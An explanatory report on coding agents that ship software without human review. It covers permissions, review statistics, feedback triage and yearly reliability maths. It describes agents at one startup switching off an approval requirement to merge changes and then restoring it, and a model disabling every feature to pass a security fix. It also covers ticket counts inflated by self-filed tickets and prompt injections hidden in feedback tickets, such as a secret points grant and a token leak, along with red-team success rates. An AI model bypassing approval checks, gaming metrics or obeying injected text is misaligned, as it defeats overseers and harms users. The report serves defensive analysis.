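# Coding agents that change software without human review: reliability, permissions and monitoring

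## What an unattended coding agent does, and what human review was for

A coding agent is an AI system that changes software. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, and it reads the existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests, and tries again when a test fails. Traditionally, a second developer reads the result before anyone uses it. An *unattended coding agent* edits, tests and ships software without a person watching or approving its steps. Some organisations already work this way for part of their software. The safeguards needed to make this reasonable depend largely on what the software can access or change.

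The pressure to drop human review comes from volume. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, reports that GitHub, the website where most public software projects keep their code, counted 220 million merged changes a month in autumn 2026. That figure had tripled in less than a year. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, averaged about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and passed 30,000 a day in September. Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, writes in Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that verification, review and security now slow the team down, while writing code rarely does.

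### One change to an equipment-request tool

Imagine a company of 60 employees with a small internal tool for requesting laptops, monitors and chairs. The tool has one database, links to the staff directory and can send email. An unattended agent makes all the changes to the tool, about 20 a week or 1,000 a year.

An employee writes in the tool's feedback box that her request for a monitor has sat for nine days because her manager is on leave. In response, the agent writes itself a task to send requests to an approver's deputy when the approver is away. It opens the *repository*, which holds the tool's code and the history of every change to it, and makes a *branch*, a separate working copy. There it edits the approval code, adds a test in which the manager is on leave, and runs all the tests. When they pass, it opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that waits for checks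 before it joins the main code.

The pull request starts the *required check*, an automatic test run that a change must pass before it can be accepted. Most careful teams also require approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how Bashi AI, a London financial-software startup, allows a change into its main code only if the required check has passed and an account other than the author's has approved it. The equipment tool requires the check but not the approval. Once the check passes, the agent proceeds to the *merge*, which makes the change part of the main code. The merge starts the *deployment*, in which scripts put the new version on the server that employees use. A deputy receives an email about a monitor before lunch.

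The agent then reads the next complaints. One may well come from that deputy, asking why the tool doesn't show that they changed departments in March.

Spawn, an online game company, runs a much larger loop of this kind. Its founder, Jacob Sansbury, whom Willison quotes, says about 60% of the work starts from a production error, a bug report, an oddity in the logs or a feature request. A bug report goes directly to an agent, which decides whether the bug is real, and the player who reported it usually has a fix within an hour. Spawn can undo a broken change in 30 seconds, and it treats an hour without a release as its most severe type of incident. AI usage costs the company over $3 million a month, thirty times its payroll. Willison thought the arrangement was working surprisingly well for a game, but had trouble imagining it for software with higher stakes.

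### Three permissions under one word

People call all of this "autonomy", and the word runs together three permissions that a company can grant separately.

An unattended coding agent can have three kinds of permission. The first is permission to act without a person approving each command. This matters while the agent is still working, because an agent with the wrong access can delete a database before it opens a pull request. Many companies already grant this permission by approving commands automatically. The second is permission to merge without review, which determines what reaches users. The third is permission to choose what to build. The equipment agent uses it when it reads a complaint about a slow approval and concludes that the company needs a rule about deputies, which nobody requested.

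A single scale hides these differences. AI Engineer (2026), a conference site, describes a ladder that runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a "software factory" in which agents build, test and ship. Agents need not gain permissions in the fixed order that such a ladder suggests. A company could let an agent merge unread changes while a manager writes every task, or let it pick its own tasks while a developer reads every line. Even at the top level a person supplies the goals, so the equipment agent, which finds its own tasks in the feedback box, is more autonomous in that respect than any agent on the ladder.

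There is evidence that, in practice, agents can hold some of these permissions without the others. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, traced 29,585 agent pull requests, nearly all from 2025, and recorded who started and who merged each one. With three of the tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, the agent started at least 96% of the pull requests, but an automated account carried out fewer than 0.1% of the merges. "Started" means only that the agent made the first recorded edit. The figure doesn't show whether a person first typed a request such as "fix the login page", so it is weak evidence of how often agents choose their own work. The equipment agent holds all three permissions, a combination much rarer than any one of them.

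### What the reviewer did

A reviewer's obvious job is to find faults, and human reviewers have done it less thoroughly than the approval process suggests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced automated review, and 54% did afterwards. These figures do not measure how many faults each kind of reviewer missed, because a pull request without comments may have been fine and a comment does not always identify a real bug. But they make it hard to treat the old approvals as proof that somebody had looked closely. Three members of the Claude Code team, whom Willison quotes, argue that asking whether a human read the code is a poor substitute for asking what could go wrong with the change and which check would catch it.

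That argument works well for faults and less well for the rest of what reviewers did.

Review also gave people a chance to agree on what to build. Spawn once had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model apply fixes from a security review. The model removed the insecure parts by switching off every feature and marking each one to come back later, so nothing worked. It had done the task in a narrow sense, but anyone who knew what the product was for would have sent the change back. The rule about deputies raises a similar, less obvious problem, because the code may be perfect even if the company never meant deputies to approve spending. Tests can't settle what the company meant unless someone has first written the policy down. Fung still wants people involved in legal risk, security-sensitive code and matters of product taste.

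Human review also spread knowledge of the code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which review helped newcomers learn a system and kept a team aware of what its members were doing. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted by Willison, says that much of the delay from asking colleagues about their code was waste, but that some of it was how people found out whether they still agreed about the system. When an agent writes and merges code alone, nobody has that conversation. Anthropic's team now asks Claude about the code before looking for an author, which is sensible as long as Claude is available and its answers are correct.

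Finally, review kept one person from changing a system alone. Auditors call this *separation of duties*, which means that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. It works even when the reviewer often misses bugs, because an employee who wants to add something improper has to get a colleague to approve it. An agent that approves its own work removes that obstacle for everyone who can influence the agent, which in the equipment tool means anyone with access to the feedback box. Responsibility remains even without human approval. Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsing a change from answering for it, and note that a team may still have to answer for code that none of its members endorsed.

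An unattended agent therefore needs four substitutes. More tests will supply part of the first and very little of the others.

### How often changes merge without a reviewer

The most current public figures come from a small sample. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an index of agent activity on GitHub, covers 230 agent pull requests merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026 in "significant" public repositories, which belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). For 44.3% of these pull requests, no person other than the author appeared as a reviewer. Rates of human review varied widely between agents, with 87.5% for changes from Cursor and 33.3% for those from Claude Code.

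A later edition, Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), covers 268 pull requests from 16 July to 14 August and puts the unreviewed share at 54.5%. It is probably safer not to treat the ten-point difference from two months earlier as a real rise. With samples of this size, chance alone can move each figure by about six points in either direction. The index also includes at most 120 pull requests per agent, although the agents differ enormously in output. Amplifying (2026) counts about 94,000 pull requests per weekday from Claude Code and about 1,400 from Devin. Weighting each agent's review rate by its output removes the rise, giving an unreviewed share of roughly 60% for the first period and 56% for the second. This correction is crude, since the output figures include small personal projects and pull requests that never merged.

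Some of the difference in review rates between agents may come from how reviews are counted. Copilot opens pull requests from its own account, so the developer who assigned the work can count as an outside reviewer. When Claude Code works through a developer's account, as it did at Bashi AI, that developer is the author, so their reading of the code does not count as a review. This cannot explain all of the difference, because Devin also has its own account and its review rate is low.

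Larger counts, mostly from 2025, seem at first to contradict each other. Agarwal and colleagues, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues in *On Autopilot?* (2026), and Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) all searched GitHub's records for traces of review. So did Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology, whose results appear in Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

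| Source | Agent pull requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged, in 2,860 repositories, May 2025 to February 2026 | No human review at all: over 50% at the start, about 12% at the end |
| Gao and colleagues | 19,263 merged, written by a person with an agent | No review or comment from another person: 79% |
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596, merged or not | No recorded review, human or AI: 61% |
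| Help Net Security | 25,264, May to July 2025 | One developer reviewed, corrected and merged: 79% |

Most of the disagreement is about how to classify the developer who starts the agent, reads its work and merges it. That developer is an independent second reader if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool. Agarwal and colleagues found that, averaged over projects and over the whole period, 34.5% of merged agent changes had no human reviewer and a further 40.1% were reviewed only by the pull request's own author, so a second person had looked at about a quarter. Depending on how that developer is classified, the same data can be read as showing that oversight is recovering or that it barely exists.

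Projects seem to choose which changes to leave unreviewed. In the same data, 69% of agent changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of bug fixes. People also pay closer attention when the author is clearly a machine. Gao and colleagues found that only 1.3% of pull requests from agents' own accounts closed without any human comment or review.

The figure that matters for an unattended agent is the share of its changes that no person read, and GitHub's records do not show it. A developer may read every change in an editor without leaving a record, and a recorded approval may come from an agent using a person's account, as happened in 71 of 263 merges at Bashi AI. In mid-2026, probably about half of merged agent changes in established public projects had no second human reader, and some smaller share had no human reader.

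These counts mostly miss private companies, but a few have described what they do. The web-hosting company Vercel no longer requires review. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* reports that an automated reviewer now approves low-risk changes to its customer-support software, and that the company merges 2.4 times as many pull requests as it did before using agents.

### Why a small internal system comes first

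If a company wants to try this, the equipment tool is a natural place. The company knows all 60 users by name, and they can complain to someone down the corridor. If the tool breaks for an afternoon, people can email the office manager, and a monitor someone ordered arrives a day late. Fung's team at Anthropic already works in much the same way, giving prototypes to colleagues and acting on their feedback, but with people still involved in the process.

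The tool can do more harm than that suggests. It can look up every employee in the company directory and send email from the company's own address. A bug in a loop could send each employee four hundred reminders. Someone who gained control of the agent could send all 60 employees a believable request for a password. The tool connects to the directory and mail system with the company's keys, which may well give access to more than an equipment request needs.

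Small projects also have few people to review agents' changes. Raida and Hou found that repositories with one to five contributors averaged 50 agent pull requests in three months, far more than those with larger teams, although a few very heavy users account for most of that. Even in the busiest small projects, most agent changes went through a single reviewer, according to Help Net Security. Small teams tend to share powerful accounts. Bashi AI had three engineers, and its agents used the technical lead's login, which could change the rules protecting the main code. Manji reports that agents several times used this login to turn off the approval requirement, merge a change, and turn the requirement back on.

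## Turning user feedback into changes

The equipment agent gets its tasks from employees' messages, but complaints are poor specifications. The employee whose monitor request sat for nine days reported the delay but didn't say whether the tool had a fault, what should happen instead, or who in the company could approve the change. When people run the process, a product manager or developer usually settles these questions before anyone edits code. An unattended agent has to settle them itself or recognise that it can't.

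### From a complaint to a task

Complaints rarely arrive in one place. Brex's *How we built an agent that turns customer feedback into shipped fixes* describes an agent at the financial-software company that searches the issue tracker, chat channels, call transcripts and research interviews for small annoyances. The agent removes personal information before processing what it finds. Error logs can also be a source. Conffab's *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Engineering* summarises a talk about a platform for teachers and students that turns its production logs into bug tickets, about half of which Claude resolves without human coding. The equipment agent needs both complaints and error logs, because the log will show that an email failed to send, but the nine-day wait produced no error.

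The agent then merges reports of the same problem. Brex's agent rewrites each complaint as a standard description of the underlying problem, so a complaint about having to scroll back up and one about a page losing the user's place go on the same ticket. Brex acts only on problems that at least two independent sources mention. A company of 60 people can't use that threshold, because it would exclude problems like the monitor complaint, which came from one employee and was worth fixing. Merging can also hide disagreements. Two people who write that approvals are broken may want opposite fixes, so the ticket should link to the original messages, as Brex's tickets do.

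The agent then has to decide whether the report describes a fault, a wish or a misunderstanding. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) gives an example from KubeStellar Console, an open-source server dashboard that coding agents largely maintain. A user reported that the dashboard showed a group of servers as "healthy" although some programs on it could not start. Within ten minutes the system replied that "healthy" describes the servers, and that programs have a separate status. Anderson counts this as a correctly recognised misunderstanding. That is probably right, but the user's confusion is also evidence that "healthy" is a poor label, and an agent that only explains the design loses that evidence. If three employees misread the same screen, the equipment agent should treat the screen as faulty.

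Misclassifying feedback matters because an agent can fix a bug on its own, but a feature request may need someone's approval. *The app that fixes itself*, a developer's account of a personal reading app maintained by agents, mentions that the app's intake system was labelling bug reports as features. The developer filed a ticket, and an agent fixed the classifier. In the equipment tool, the opposite error would be worse, because an agent could treat "I can't see my colleague's request" as a bug and change who can see requests without approval. An agent that can edit its own classifier can also change which requests need approval.

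Little research covers the whole process of turning user feedback into changes. *TianoForge* (2026), a triage system for firmware projects, notes that most earlier work handles only one or two steps, such as finding duplicates or setting priorities. Errors add up across steps. If each of four steps were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, about one report in five would be handled wrongly in at least one step.

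A task also needs a test of success, and agents are weak at writing one. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before coding with a validated list of what they needed to know. Claude Code, averaged over six models, covered 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to do it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and how to verify the change. The other two agents covered fewer of the points about where to edit, and their coverage declined in the same order. In KubeStellar, Copilot once opened a pull request described as adding drag-and-drop for new workloads, but the change was tiny and did not match the request. The pull request was closed after eight minutes.

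A test for the monitor complaint should be based on the complaint itself and check that no request waits more than three working days without reaching someone who can approve it. The more obvious test, that a request goes to the deputy when the manager is on leave, checks the agent's solution. It can pass while the employee is still waiting, for example because the deputy has changed departments.

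### Asking, and checking afterwards

When a request is unclear, coding agents tend to assume a likely meaning and write the code without pointing out the ambiguity. This was the most common failure in single-turn tasks in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions. For example, an agent might take "clean up" to mean deleting every row of data with a missing value. Some agents noticed a problem but only asked for "more details", without saying which details they needed.

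Agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, according to *CONTRA* (2026). An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, writes several programs from the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. If an employee wants the tool to "remind my manager", one program might send an email after a day and another after a week, so ClarifyGPT would ask how long to wait. But it also asks many unnecessary questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which used 700 underspecified programming tasks and a simulated user, warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and give the agent irrelevant material.

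When the reading app's agent needs an answer from a user, it marks the ticket as waiting and posts its question in the app. The same session resumes when the user replies. The equipment tool also needs a rule for when an employee never replies, and the safest default is to leave the tool unchanged.

After the release, someone has to check whether the complaint has been resolved. The software company Aampe checks before release. Its agent, Patches, puts each change on a live copy of the product and asks the person who filed the ticket to try it, repeating this until they are satisfied. This catches fixes that solve the wrong problem, but it won't show how approvals work over the next month. The equipment agent could email the employee a week after the release. Since many people ignore these emails, it should also check the database for requests that are still stuck.

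### Where people still decide

Brex and Aampe both keep a person between the agent and the customer. Brex's agents choose which problems to work on, but each problem must affect only the frontend (the part of the software that users see), carry little risk, be frequent or very annoying, have two sources, take at most two days and add no new feature. The system found 71 candidates in its first two days, and 33 had shipped or were in progress when Brex described the system. Aampe also limits its agent, Patches, to the frontend, because a bad change there can break a view but can't delete a database. In one month Patches closed 99 tickets for about $625, which also paid for work on 43 others.

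A customer of Versey, a startup that sells a writing app, mentioned on a call that the text on a button was too technical. One agent listened to the call and created a task, and another shipped new wording. According to Taylor's *Autonomous Product Development*, nobody on the product team had heard the call or knew of the request. Taylor calls the system a very early preview at a single company, and reports that it spent $2,400 overnight the first time the team turned it on.

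| System | Who chooses the task | Who checks the result | Who decides to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brex | Agents, within six rules | A human reviewer | The same reviewer |
| Aampe | A designer or customer-service employee | The requester, then a developer | The developer; the agent then merges |
| Taylor (Versey) | An agent that listens to calls | No person | An agent |
| *The app that fixes itself* | The only user | The same user, after release | An agent |

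The reading app looks like the closest match for the equipment tool, but its developer is its only user. The app is small, and in one weekend its agents fixed 25 tickets and merged and deployed the changes without anyone reading the code. The only person those changes could hurt was the owner who asked for them. In a company of 60, one employee can ask for a change that burdens a second and that a third would object to. The app's developer still considers human approval important for other software.

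Restricting the agent to the frontend would avoid many of these conflicts, but it would prevent most of what makes the equipment agent useful, including the rule about deputies.

### Who may ask for what

Even if an agent understands a request perfectly and can build it without bugs, it needs to know whether the person asking is entitled to the change. Three requests to the equipment tool show how much entitlement can vary.

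Suppose an employee asks for the "Submit" button to say "Send to my manager". The agent can make this change alone because it affects only wording, anyone who dislikes it can complain, and undoing it takes minutes. One sentence of written policy is enough to permit changes to wording and layout, except for text that states a rule, a price or a commitment. Changing "Request" to "Order" is riskier because employees might conclude that the company had already bought the item.

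The next request is "let managers see everyone's requests". "Everyone" might mean the manager's own team or the whole company, so the agent should ask which is meant. Either way, more people may see what employees have written, which may include a back injury mentioned in a request for a special chair. The request comes from the managers who would gain access, and nobody has consulted the employees.

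What the agent may do here depends on the company's written access list, which states which records and fields each role can see. If the list already lets managers see their own team's requests and the tool hides some of them, the tool has a fault and the agent can fix it. If the list doesn't allow it, the feedback is a request for new access, and the agent should pass it to whoever is responsible for staff data and change nothing in the meantime.

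Suppose the sales department wants a purchasing tool to approve anything under €200 automatically, while finance wants it to require two approvals for every purchase. Both requests are clear and easy to test. An agent that handles tickets one at a time could build the sales rule on Monday and replace it with the finance rule on Thursday, and all its tests would pass on both days. Deciding by vote would favour the larger department. Giving each department its own setting would let sales skip the two approvals when spending money that finance has to account for.

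The agent should notice the conflict, describe what each rule would change, and send both requests to the person who owns the spending rules. It can do this only if the company has named that person and keeps a record of earlier decisions to check new requests against. The old rule stays in force until the owner answers. By this standard, the agent should also have sent the owner the rule about deputies, because it changed who can approve spending. The policy itself must be stored where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, an employee who dislikes it can file a ticket asking the agent to replace it.

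### Instructions hidden in feedback

Some requests are attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small Discord game bot that files its users' feature requests for a coding agent to implement. In September 2026, a request for a new command also told the agent to make the command give the requester a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. GitHub did not display these instructions to human readers, but the agent received them.

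*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that tries to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in one stream of text and has no reliable way to separate them. Injected instructions are harder to spot in user feedback than in a web page, where any instruction gives a coding agent some reason for suspicion, because nearly every feedback ticket asks the agent to do something.

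Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub and found 43 attacks that used hidden text to give instructions to AI agents. Of these, 39 were in issues, where users report bugs and request features. That is very few, but the search did not cover attacks in visible text. Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets, and 17 addressed the agent that sorts incoming issues. One bug report about Google's Gemini coding tool looked ordinary but contained hidden text telling the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy its access token somewhere it could leak.

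The equipment tool's 60 users all work for the company, which lowers the risk that someone will use feedback to misdirect the agent. But one curious employee could still do it, and outside text can get in if someone pastes a supplier's email into the feedback box.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports one of the larger tests of how well agents resist attacks. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. The agents used browsers and other tools, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as leaking private data. In auto mode, a separate model called an *action reviewer* allows or blocks each action. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in this mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review, the equivalent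 mode in OpenAI's Codex tool, and 19.03% succeeded with full access. With neither an action reviewer nor other added safeguards, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves.

Zero successes in 720 tries is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten tries at each scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. The test gives closer to 72 independent results, and zero out of 72 is compatible with attacks working in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also developed its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

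An attacker who targets one particular system can do much better. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he had hijacked Opus 5 in auto mode in 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. The two results are compatible because a test with a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, while a determined attacker keeps looking for others.

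Nakibly and Babo later replayed their 43 real attacks against newer models, using imitation tools that could do no damage. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never followed the attackers' instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest model in the test, followed them in eight attacks, seven of which targeted issue-sorting agents. A company will be tempted to use a cheap model like this to read every incoming message. Resistance also had a drawback, because Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so a real bug report with an attack inside it would have gone unhandled.

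Removing hidden text before the model read it stopped all of these attacks, and the equipment tool should remove it too. This doesn't stop malicious requests written in visible text. Nakibly and Babo also advise giving an agent that sorts issues no secrets and no write access beyond what it needs, so that it can do little damage if hijacked. Limiting the agent's network access can contain some of the remaining damage.

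That advice favours separate agents, one to read feedback and another to change code. Brex divides the work this way, but Aampe combined its original three agents into one because they kept losing context and spent much of their time handing work to each other. For the equipment tool, the division is probably worth some lost efficiency, but it can't replace the policy on who may request which changes. Even an accurate summary of the Discord request would include a million points for the requester as a requirement, and the coding agent would then build it.

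### When closed tickets become the goal

A company that no longer reads an agent's changes will want a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Closed tickets are the easiest to count, but they can overstate progress. Anderson reports that in KubeStellar, issues closed per day rose 37-fold between January and April 2026, from 4 to 150, while merged pull requests rose fivefold, from 16 to 81. Some of this gap is harmless, since one change can close several tickets and some tickets need only a reply. But the system also files its own tickets, and its automatic quality checks alone created and resolved 654 in 100 days.

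*An AI Builds a Doom Clone While You Sleep* describes a hobby game whose agent invents new tickets whenever fewer than three remain. This is a reasonable way to keep a game growing, but an agent with a target for closed tickets could meet it by inventing tickets and closing them, without helping any users.

KubeStellar also tracked how many of the agents' pull requests its maintainer accepted, and adjusted their work to match. In one category, for Kubernetes add-ons called operators, the maintainer had merged 11 pull requests and closed 129, so the system stopped taking on such work. Anderson presents this as the system learning what the maintainer valued, and it did avoid a lot of wasted effort. But dropping the category would have raised the overall acceptance rate even if users still needed the work and the agents were just bad at it. After a weekly review of merged changes, the system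 also advised its agents to keep changes under 50 lines, because short ones did best. A measure like this can stop reflecting what users want even when nobody cheats, and Anderson warns about that danger.

The equipment agent won't have an acceptance rate, because no person accepts or rejects its changes. User ratings could replace that measure, but the employees who give them aren't always the people who bear the cost. If the tool approved every request under €200, the employees who got their monitors would rate it highly, and finance wouldn't find out about the spending until the end of the quarter. People who have stopped using a tool also tend not to rate it. KubeStellar surveys its users only after their fifth session, which leaves out anyone who quit before then. Ratings are also noisy in a small company. With ten ratings a month, one annoyed employee can lower the average on a five-point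 scale by 0.4.

It is better to measure the thing people complained about. For the monitor complaint, that is the number of requests that wait more than three working days, which comes from the database and doesn't depend on how the agent labels its tickets. The company should count the agent's own tickets separately and track complaints that come back. It should keep the script that produces these figures where the agent can't change it, since an agent that can change the tool could otherwise change the count. Once a month, the office manager could pick five closed complaints and ask the people who made them whether anything got better.

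## How reliable the agent must be over a year of changes

Suppose the equipment agent understands every complaint and always picks the right change. It still has to release 1,000 changes a year without breaking the tool, and even rare errors add up over that many releases. Calculating how low the error rate needs to be is simple, but measuring the actual rate is much harder because a tool this small produces very little evidence.

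### The yearly calculation

A *harmful change* is a released change that causes damage or that someone has to undo. If each change has a chance q of being harmful, the company should expect nq harmful changes out of n.

If each change independently has a probability q of doing harm, the chance that none of n changes does harm is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is small, this is very close to e^(−nq), so the chance of a year without harm depends almost entirely on nq, the expected number of harmful changes that year.

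An agent that gets 99.5% of its changes right has a q of 0.5%. In the equipment tool, it would cause about five harmful changes a year and have less than a 1% chance of causing none. With a q of 0.1%, it would cause one harmful change a year on average and have a 37% chance of causing none. For a 90% chance of a year without harmful changes, q has to be about 0.01%, or one harmful change in 10,000.

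Five harmful changes a year may be acceptable if they are minor, such as a broken button or a reminder sent twice, but not if one of them shows every employee's home address to the whole company. If one harmful change in 20 is that serious, a q of 0.5% means a serious one about every four years. The company therefore needs a separate, much lower limit for serious harm. Since q includes only harmful changes that reach users, checks before release can lower it even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

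### Why faults cluster

The formula treats each change's chance of failure as independent of the others, but the same model writes all the changes and tends to repeat its mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, runs each agent six times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the equipment agent misunderstands part-time working patterns, it will probably get most changes involving them wrong.

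An agent also builds on its own earlier code. In one example from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent split some input into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in its next task and failed that one too. It solved the second task when it started from the human developers' code instead.

Clustering doesn't change the expected number of harmful changes, but it makes them less evenly spread over time. Suppose q is 0.5% and harmful changes always come in batches of five. The equipment tool would then have an average of one batch a year, and its chance of a clean year would rise from under 1% to about 37%. Some other years would have ten or more harmful changes. A company that had a clean first year could easily conclude that its agent was much more reliable than it is.

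### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the agent has made n changes and none has caused harm. The true rate might be zero, or the company might have been lucky. The usual convention is to rule out any value of q that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n changes with no harmful ones, the company can be 95% confident that the harmful-change rate is below about 3/n.

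| Harmful-change rate (q) | Expected harmful changes a year | Chance of a clean year | Clean changes needed to show that q is lower | Time this takes the equipment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% | 300 | 15 weeks |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.7% | 600 | 30 weeks |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% | 3,000 | 3 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% | 30,000 | 30 years |

A first year with no harmful changes would show only that q is below 0.3%, which still allows three harmful changes in the second year. To show that q is below 0.1%, the equipment tool would need three such years.

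Even a very good agent would often fail this test. An agent whose true rate of harmful changes was 0.03%, about a third of the target, would get through 3,000 changes without harm only about 41% of the time. A single harmful change raises the number of changes needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. The evidence is weaker still if faults are clustered. If they come in batches of five, 1,000 clean changes provide only as much evidence as about 200 independent ones, and the upper limit on the rate of harmful changes after a clean year rises from 0.3% to 1.5%.

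The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every harmful change. If a change makes the tool show managers notes they shouldn't see, they may have no reason to complain, and the agent's record won't include the error.

A company with a small system can't show that its agent is safe within a useful time from its own changes alone, so it needs evidence from elsewhere. Fifty companies with similar tools would together make 50,000 changes a year, enough in principle to put a limit of 0.006% on q. But they would have to run the same agent on similar work, agree on what counts as harm and report their failures honestly. Pooling their results also wouldn't make faults independent, because a model that mishandles the end of summer time will do so in all 50 companies on the same weekend. The companies would still learn about the problem from each other.

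### An upgrade restarts the count

Three years is also far longer than any company is likely to keep the same model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The equipment agent would make about 215 changes in two and a half months. If all of them were clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound on q of about 1.4%, and the count would restart with the next model. A company that always switched to the newest model at that pace could never show that its current agent's q was below about 1.4%.

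A newer model will usually be better on average, but it may still have new faults in particular kinds of work. The rest of the agent is the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that the very rapid development of coding agents' harnesses did not consistently make the agents better. To keep the agent the same, a company would have to freeze the harness as well as the model.

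Freezing both for years would mean giving up improvements. A reasonable compromise is to have the new version redo several hundred old tickets in a copy of the tool before it replaces the current version. This takes days, while 500 new tickets would take 25 weeks to arrive. The results are weaker evidence than live use because they can reveal only the kinds of harm that the tests can detect.

### What time horizons measure

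METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of how much work AI agents can do. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent can safely run unsupervised.

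*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. It puts the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Few changes to the equipment tool would take a developer even one day.

But a 50% success rate is far from 99.9%. METR also calculates an 80% time horizon, which is much shorter. For GPT-5, now an old model, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve, the S-shaped kind METR uses, drawn through those two points reaches 99% success at tasks of about half a minute and 99.9% at tasks of less than two seconds. Such a curve shows roughly where an agent starts to struggle, but no software change takes two seconds, so the curve can't be used to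 estimate failures that happen once in a thousand attempts.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 50% figures are uncertain. Cotra gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed.

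The curve also has a problem with short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take about 30. Many changes to the equipment tool probably fall in that range, so a developer's estimate that one change would take ten minutes and another 20 is little help in deciding which is safer.

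METR's tasks are also better defined than most real work, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The rule about deputies also depended on judgment, although its code was simple.

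### Success on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often its agents complete tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, agents completed 23% in March and 46% in October. Success depended heavily on the kind of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes the agents as good at watching tests and shaky at writing core code.

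These figures are for AI research, which is much harder than routing a monitor request, so they don't predict how often the equipment agent will fail. The differences between kinds of task matter more here. Suppose 900 of the equipment agent's changes each year affect wording and layout, with a q of 0.02%, and the other 100 affect who can see or approve things, with a q of 2%. The company should expect about 2.2 harmful changes a year, two of them from the smaller group. The average rate, about 0.2%, is far from the rate for either group. If the company didn't let the agent change permissions, it would avoid over 90% of the harmful changes and lose only a tenth of all the agent's changes.

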